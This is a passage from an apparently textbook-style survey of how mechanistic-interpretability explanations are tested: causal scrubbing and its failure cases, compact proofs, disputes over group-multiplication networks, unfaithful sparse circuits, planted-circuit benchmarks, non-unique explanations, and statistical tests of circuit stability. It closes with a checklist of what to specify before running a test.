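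| Mode | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model cannot compute the hash, so half of its guesses are right. A guess scores an average of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 points in EASY mode and (10 − 20)/2 = −5 points in HARD mode. The model therefore guesses in EASY mode and outputs "I don't know" in HARD mode, for an average score of (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

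One false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. The interpretation graph has a single node for this output, and scrubbing may replace an input with any other input that gives the node the same value. Suppose the reference input is in HARD mode and its correct answer is 1. Half of the matching inputs are also in HARD mode, and on these the model outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which the model guesses 1, which is the right answer to the reference input and earns 10 points. The average score for HARD inputs is therefore 5.

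For an EASY reference input, half of the matching inputs are in HARD mode and score 0. The other half lead to the model's usual guess, worth 0.5 on average, so the score falls to 0.25. Overall, the scrubbed model scores

(5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625

This is more than ten times the real model's score, even though the hypothesis is wrong about every HARD input. The scrubbing algorithm has to use the correct answers to find matching inputs, so its choice of inputs brings information about those answers into the run.

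An interchange intervention would reject the hypothesis at once, because the high-level model and the network give different outputs on every HARD input. A score far above the original model's is also a warning. But a hypothesis that wrongly adds information may also leave out something useful, and the two errors can offset each other, bringing the score back to about 100%.

### Missing inhibitors and diluted errors

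Many rules of thumb work only on some inputs, and a model may have other parts that suppress them when they don't apply. Redwood Research gives as an example the heads in the indirect-object circuit that work against copying a name. On a dataset where copying is always right, these heads only hurt performance. A hypothesis that treats them as unimportant weakens their effect, and the resulting improvement can hide the fact that the hypothesis also omits a useful part. Adding inputs on which the rule fails would help expose the omission, because the inhibiting parts improve performance there.

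Sampling random errors separately can also hide an omission. Drawing two equal halves of an error from different inputs halves the error's variance, so an average squared error of 4 falls to 2. The hypothesis can then leave out a useful term whose removal adds 2 to the average squared error and still appear to recover all of the loss.

Something similar happened in Redwood's experiments with parentheses. In the version of the horizon hypothesis that recovered 77% of the loss, everything head 2.1 read at a given position came from a single string. A more specific version took that information in four pieces, each from a different string, three with the same horizon result at that position and one chosen at random. This recovered 84%, although more specific hypotheses normally score lower. Mixing the strings diluted the misleading signs of imbalance that any one of them carried. Redwood did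 not accept the improvement as genuine, because the more specific hypothesis also permits taking all four pieces from the same string, which gives 77% again.

### A critic who adds detail

Redwood Research proposed catching such cases with an adversarial critic, who may add detail to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if the original hypothesis and the critic's addition both permit it. In the graph, each node of the combined hypothesis holds a pair of values, one from the original hypothesis and one from the addition. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something that matters.

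In the hash game, the critic can add the mode. HARD inputs can then replace only HARD inputs, the model outputs "I don't know" on all of them, and the score drops from 2.625 to the true value of 0.25. In the XOR example, the critic can add the question "is the input 10?". The inputs 00 and 10 can then each be replaced only by itself, and their errors are 0. The inputs 01 and 11 can still replace each other, with an average error of 1/2. The average error over all four inputs falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which shows that the hypothesis is false.

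The explanation in the addition example still passes this procedure. Whatever the critic adds about the last number, if two inputs remain interchangeable, each is equally likely to replace the other. The effects of these two swaps on the absolute error cancel, so the average stays at 2. A stricter critic could choose the most damaging permitted swap instead of sampling at random. Always inserting +1 gives errors of 2 and 4, which average 3. But this critic can also make a good explanation fail by exploiting its random noise, as with the interference in the one-neuron model.

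A harder problem arises when the critic wants to rewrite the network's computation. For example, if two neurons have activations (4, 2), a researcher may split the pair into (3, 3) + (1, −1) and claim that only the first term matters. A critic may prefer (4, 0) + (0, 2), with one term per neuron. Both rewrites give the same output as the network, but swapping the term (1, −1) is not the same as swapping either neuron's activation, so the rule "permit only what both sides permit" has no clear meaning. Redwood knew of no general way to combine such hypotheses, and the Alignment Research Center had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it.

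The procedure also needs a separate reward for specific hypotheses, because the critic cannot add anything to a hypothesis that treats everything as important. Redwood considered limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce the entropy of the scrubbed inputs, but did not settle on a solution.

Redwood regards explanations of networks as defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn one that looked sound. It suspects that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. On this view, an explanation that a critic has failed to refute is like a scientific theory that has survived attempts to refute it, and how much we should trust it depends on how good the critic was.

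### Proofs that assume the worst

By contrast, no later argument can overturn a mathematical proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy. A program computes the bound from the model's weights, using shortcuts from the explanation so that it needn't try every input. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the program assumes the worst case for accuracy, so a false explanation can make the bound lower but can't push it above the true accuracy.

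Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number n as to n − 1, and copies what it attends to.

| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
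| Use the explanation of the head to skip most of those as well | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The first method gives a perfect bound without any explanation, so a tight bound is evidence of understanding only when its proof is short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the proof method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, whereas causal scrubbing scores only performance.

Small errors add up in a compact proof, because it has to cover the worst case. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 random terms of size 0.01 unexplained. Many would cancel, so they would typically combine to about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such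 errors don't build up. Compact proofs therefore tend to err in the opposite direction from causal scrubbing, by failing to support explanations that are largely right.

### Two accounts of the same networks

The difference between the two approaches mattered in a dispute over networks that multiply permutations. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group. Multiplying two of them means applying one after the other. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that small networks multiply permutations by turning each one into a matrix and multiplying the matrices.

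Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. A coset is a certain kind of subset of a group, such as the 24 permutations that send object 1 to position 5. In their account, each neuron does not activate when the product belongs to a particular coset, and the network combines many such signals to find the answer. The activations of more than 99% of the neurons depended on cosets to some degree. Removing the neurons that did not fit this account left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks.

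Stander and colleagues then changed the networks in several ways, and the results agreed with their predictions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated some of these tests on a network that adds numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups from which to form useful cosets, so this network cannot use the coset method. The tests came out the same way:

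| Change to the network | Permutations: accuracy | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the vectors for the left and right inputs | 1% | Performance collapses |
| Reverse the sign of one input's vectors | 0% | Performance collapses |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | Performance holds |
| Replace the neurons' function max(0, x) with the absolute value of x | 100%, with a lower loss | Performance improves |

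The last result can be explained without the coset account, though it had looked like especially good evidence because the matrix account did not predict it. The function max(0, x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and in these networks the contributions from x/2 add up to zero. Using |x| instead therefore roughly doubles the scores for every answer and makes the network more confident. The coset account could have failed the interventions, but passing them did little to favour it over other accounts.

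Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. Each network learns small sets of vectors, and each element of the group rearranges the vectors within a set, much as rotating a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. Clusters of neurons compare all pairs of vectors in a set. If they do this exactly, the network is right by the same margin on every input, so a program can check the idealised network by running it once.

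To turn an explanation into a proof, the program builds an ideal network, which is the network as it would be if the explanation were exact. It then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the ideal network and these differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right too. The coset explanation gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for all 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input.

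For roughly half of the networks, however, the new account also gave a guarantee of 0%. When the researchers inspected these networks, they found that many did deviate from the explanation, for instance because some pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues do not treat a bound of 0% as a refutation, since the neurons do have the properties that both earlier groups described, and a better proof might get a higher bound from the coset account.

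### Small circuits that work differently from the model

The most direct recent case of misleading success involves weight-sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues searched their sparse models for the smallest circuit that still does a task well. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces much of this work and confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, which look interpretable. It also shows that these circuits can work differently from the model.

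In one test, Drori made up a task that the model had no reason to have learned. The next word had to be "is" after a phrase with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the genuine task of choosing "he" or "she". The search could evidently build a mechanism by choosing what to remove, even when the model did not have one.

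Circuits for genuine tasks also work differently from the full model. When the full model chooses a pronoun, one head attends strongly to the name, but in the circuit the same head spreads its attention evenly over the text. The circuit still works because the search kept only value nodes that respond to names and almost nothing else. In another circuit, a node activates negatively on female names, while in the full model it activates positively on male names.

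Drori also tested sentences in which "him" or "her" refers back to the first of two people. He searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, where a circuit can succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model gets 89% of these sentences right, and 81% when both names have the same gender, so it can't rely on the second name alone. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 found a circuit with a low loss. Many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender. They had used the second name's gender instead of the first's, and their scores on the original sentences didn't show this because the two are perfectly correlated there.

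Some of the success came from the same rescaling that contributes to self-repair. When most nodes are removed, this rescaling turns a weak signal for the right answer into a strong one. When Drori held the scale at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Holding the scale there made the circuits generalise better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so it is not a complete solution.

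These results are evidence against the search for circuits, not against training models with sparse weights. They may exaggerate the problem in the original work, because Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. A researcher replying to him suggested removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once, much as Bushnaq and colleagues do with pieces of a model's weights.

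Another safeguard is to test an explanation on more varied data, since a part's role in one task may differ from its role elsewhere. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* does this by examining individual weights on the full training distribution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose title refers to a brain scan that seemed to find activity in a dead fish, recommends comparing each explanation with explicit alternatives. It warns that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The network that adds modulo 53 and the nonsense task were comparisons of this kind. Each showed that a result could seem to support an explanation even when the mechanism it described was absent.

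## Checking the tests on networks whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows the true mechanism of most trained networks, so nobody can say whether a test was right to accept an explanation. Researchers therefore build networks with a mechanism they chose. For each network, they run the test on the true explanation and several false ones, then count how many false explanations pass and how many true ones fail.

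Even a low error rate can be too high if researchers try many explanations. Suppose a test passes 95% of true explanations and 5% of false ones, and a researcher tries 20 false explanations for every true one. For every 100 true explanations tried, an average of 95 true ones and 100 false ones pass, so more than half of the explanations that pass are false.

### A graph that adds four digits

The team that devised the XOR counterexample also ran a check of this kind on causal scrubbing. They built a graph that adds four digits from 0 to 9 in order:

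((x1 + x2) + x3) + x4

They wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order of the digits, and estimated each scrubbed loss from 10,000 resamples. The true order had a mean squared error of 0. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, since x1 + x2 equals x2 + x1. The other orders had higher losses, and the loss rose as the hypothesis got more of the computation wrong. Shuffling the answers gave a loss of 68.2, close to the expected 66, which is twice the variance of the sum.

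The first step adds x1 and x2, but suppose a hypothesis claims that it adds x1 and x3. Scrubbing may then take this step's value from any input with the same x1 + x3. For [2, 5, 4, 1], it could use [4, 9, 2, 0], because x1 + x3 is 6 in both. This changes the step's value from 7 to 13, so the final sum is too high by 6.

The scrubbed loss can therefore rank hypotheses by how wrong they are, at least in favourable conditions. Here the graph makes no errors, so gains and losses cannot cancel. It also has no backup nodes, and each node carries exactly one number. The false hypotheses all make the same kind of mistake. The experiment shows that the algorithm works as intended, but it does not measure how often the algorithm would accept a false explanation of a trained network.

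### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs contain two kinds of operation. Operations that change the value at each position separately become MLPs, and operations that select positions and average their values become attention heads.

One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the network that implements it, an MLP marks each x, so the text "xacx" gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Researchers can check an explanation of this network against the program.

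The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other variable. Most of the weights and activations are zero, and the network has no superposition. A test that fails on distributed representations could therefore do well on compiled networks.

To make the networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and left the other weights as they were. The network that counts x's worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original network. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number.

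Although the training had penalised differences in every layer's output, the mechanism changed, so the program no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, since nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

### Networks trained to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train a network to contain a chosen circuit. Like Geiger and colleagues, they train the network to match a high-level model, usually a compiled transformer, after each swap. The earlier version of this training swaps only the parts that the researchers have paired with a variable, so the other parts can take on unplanned roles.

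Suppose the high-level model computes 3x + 2, and the network has three parts, A, B and C, each of which holds x. Only A has a counterpart in the high-level model. The network's output is

3A + 2 + B − C

Swapping A always has the predicted effect, because B and C cancel. But swapping B alone changes the output, even though B is not in the planted circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever swapping an unpaired part changes the answer. They trained their main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on all the validation data.

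The collection contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks than compiled weights are. Swapping the activations of parts outside the planted circuits, or replacing them with averages, had little effect, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) had an effect for some parts. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, though they consider zero ablation unreliable.

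Researchers used 16 of the networks to compare five methods of searching for circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had not found a clear difference between the two. When the circuit is known, researchers can judge whether a connection belongs in it without relying on an earlier explanation that may be incomplete.

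The way the researchers planted the circuits may have influenced the ranking. The networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfect accuracy, and this may have disadvantaged some gradient-based methods. Networks trained to respond correctly to swaps are also likely to be easy cases for tests that use swaps. Each network does only one task and has too few features to show superposition. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on a large language model, but success on them doesn't guarantee that it will.

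### Many explanations of one network

A planted mechanism may not be the only explanation that fits, so *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* scores the planted or published circuit alongside its rivals, without assuming that circuit must do best.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network computes the XOR of two bits and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the researchers listed 56 such formulas.

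They tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits that gave the right answer with everything else removed, then assigned each neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the second, they started from two candidate formulas and searched for neurons to pair with the intermediate steps. They found 159 pairings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each formula.

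Larger networks had more explanations. As hidden-layer width rose from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect pairings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off at about four gates.

These totals overstate how many different algorithms fit, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm as a separate explanation when it appears in different neurons. The task also has only four inputs apart from noise, which limits how well it can distinguish explanations. But the two formulas for XOR are different algorithms, and both passed perfectly. The problem also occurs in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits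 in the last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. If it does matter, choosing the smallest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm, and several explanations may be equally small. Non-uniqueness also complicates checks on planted mechanisms. If a test accepts an explanation that differs from the planted one, researchers may count that as a mistake even though the explanation meets all their criteria.

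### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Even if many descriptions fit one network, researchers can still ask whether two networks work the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test this without describing either algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. Then they check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network.

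Each of n rounds makes this comparison once for each network. If s is the number of times the network's own variant is at least as close, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the variant always wins, s is 2n and the score is 0, so the networks appear to use different algorithms. If it wins half the time, s is n and the score is 1, so the comparison does not distinguish between the networks.

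Sun and Toneva checked this on six known algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. They used the training method of Gupta and colleagues to make 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. Scores were high for networks that shared an algorithm. They averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

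They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, where earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The average scores within the families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. This is weaker evidence, because models in one family also share training data and a design, which could themselves make the activations similar. The method also depends on the published circuits, since the variants should change only parts that the behaviour does not need.

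### Testing circuits against chance

Any score from a finite set of inputs is partly due to chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns its three criteria into statistical tests:

- Behaviour preserved: on a random input, the circuit should outperform the model about half the time. It fails if the data show that the true rate is outside the range from 40% to 60%.
- Localisation: once researchers remove the circuit, the remaining network's score should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
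- Minimality: every connection should matter more than a useless one. To estimate the effect of useless connections, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those.

They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that other researchers had found in trained networks. One of the four handles the greater-than task, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

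| Circuit | Behaviour preserved | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: share of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The compiled circuits show that a true circuit can pass. The other circuits failed, but that does not make them arbitrary. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. However, the researchers could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections and 50% of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on performance.

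A circuit passes the tests of preserved behaviour and localisation unless there is enough evidence against it, so it can pass because there is too little data. Suppose a circuit outperforms the model on 6 of 20 prompts. It passes, because a result that low would occur a quarter of the time even if the true rate were 40%. With the same 30% rate on 2,000 prompts, it would clearly fail. The researchers did not measure how often their tests miss a bad circuit, so the failures are more informative than the passes.

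A comparison with chance can also cover the method that produced an explanation. In the procedure from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers apply the same method to B randomised networks, which keep the original's architecture but not the mechanism under study. They then calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 99 randomised networks matches the original's score, the p-value is 1/100. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies the same idea to directions in a model's activations. It fits one false direction to shuffled labels and draws another at random from the normal spread of activations, then tests both on held-out questions in the same way as the proposed direction. If the false directions have the same effect, the effect comes from the procedure, not the variable the researcher named.

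### How much circuits change between samples

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) examined whether repeating a search finds the same circuit. They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples from the original one, allowing repeats, and ran the search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

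Across three models and three tasks, the average index was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72 at that value. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8, or about 89 shared connections out of 100.

The search settings mattered even more. In a small Llama model, two versions of one search method found circuits for the greater-than task with 10 and 28 connections, only three of which they shared. The circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs, so performance would not have settled which one to report.

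Part of the instability comes from the model. Even when the researchers measured each connection's effect exactly, its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. Fast approximations added more noise. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable results do not prove that several explanations are equally valid, because a better estimate might remove some of the variation.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show that estimating activations' effects more accurately made circuits at least as stable when they resampled the data, and often more stable. A common method gradually changes one input into another, then multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. Their method multiplies each small change by the gradient at that step and adds the results. Suppose the activation stays still while the gradient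 is 3, then rises by 4 while the gradient is 1. The common method gives 4 × 2 = 8, while theirs gives the actual effect, 3 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4.

Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each sentence in a verb-agreement task. The circuits they found in GPT-2 small formed two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the sentence's template. A single circuit averaged over all the sentences may therefore describe a mixture that the model does not use on any of them.

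They also found that many extreme scores on individual sentences are harmless, because those scores come from dividing by a small number. If the model's probability difference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the circuit scores 500%, although the two changes differ by only 0.04. This helps explain the huge percentages that Miller and colleagues found for single prompts.

### Error bounds when testing stops early

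Researchers often watch results as they come in and stop testing once they look convincing. This invalidates an ordinary error bound, which assumes that the number of tests was fixed in advance. Asiaee proposes bounds that remain valid however often researchers check the results. Each score must lie between 0 and 1, and researchers must state which inputs and interventions the average score covers.

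For a fixed number of tests n, the estimate is within this distance of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 2,000 tests and δ = 5%, the distance is 0.030. To allow for repeated checking, Asiaee divides the 5% among all possible stopping points. After n tests, δ in the formula becomes 6δ/(π²n²), and the sum of these shares over all n is δ. This increases the distance after 2,000 tests to 0.070.

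A second method gives narrower bounds when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the average, a hypothetical gambler places bets that would be fair if that value were correct. With fair bets, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the method rules out every value for which this happens. On the indirect-object task, this reduced the distance from about 0.070 to 0.005. It took 102 tests to establish that a circuit of 13 heads recovered at least 90% of the behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 under the simpler method.

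The bounds also let researchers focus their tests on likely failures. If a type of swap makes up 1% of the stated distribution but 10% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of 0.1, so the average still describes the stated distribution. In one experiment, focusing the tests this way roughly doubled the number needed to confirm a good explanation, but Asiaee found it more useful for discovering failures.

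The choice of interventions can matter more than the width of the bound. Asiaee simplified a network that reads handwritten digits by removing half the neurons in one layer. The simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both estimates can be accurate because they measure agreement under different interventions.

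A narrow bound also can't fix a score that fails to capture the mechanism. In the addition example, the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss, and more samples would only make that estimate more precise. Asiaee makes the same distinction between estimating a score reliably and choosing one that captures the mechanism. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), there is still no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable.

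### What to specify before a test

No single procedure prevents all these errors, but researchers can rule out many of them by settling the following before they see the results:

1. The behaviour: define it as a number, such as a logit difference, and state what result would count against the explanation.
2. The input distribution: include inputs on which the proposed feature and its likely alternatives differ, and report results separately for each template.
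3. The nodes: say whether they are heads, neurons or learned directions, and how the researchers chose them.
4. The permitted swaps: state which activations may replace which, where the replacements come from and which swaps happen together. Report how often an input had no match except itself.
5. The baseline: use the same one for every hypothesis, and include the best constant guess.
6. The per-input score: compare the original and altered outputs on each input before averaging. *Interpretability As A Science* recommends squared differences, which cannot cancel. If the hypothesis treats some errors as noise, report the average loss as well, with an error bound for each.
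7. The rival hypotheses: test at least one plausible alternative, random circuits of the same size and a randomised network. If researchers choose the best of 20 candidates, a simple correction is to divide a 5% error allowance among them, leaving 0.25% for each.
8. The held-out data: choose the hypothesis, any learned subspace and the search settings on one set of inputs, then test them on another that contains new names, numbers and templates.
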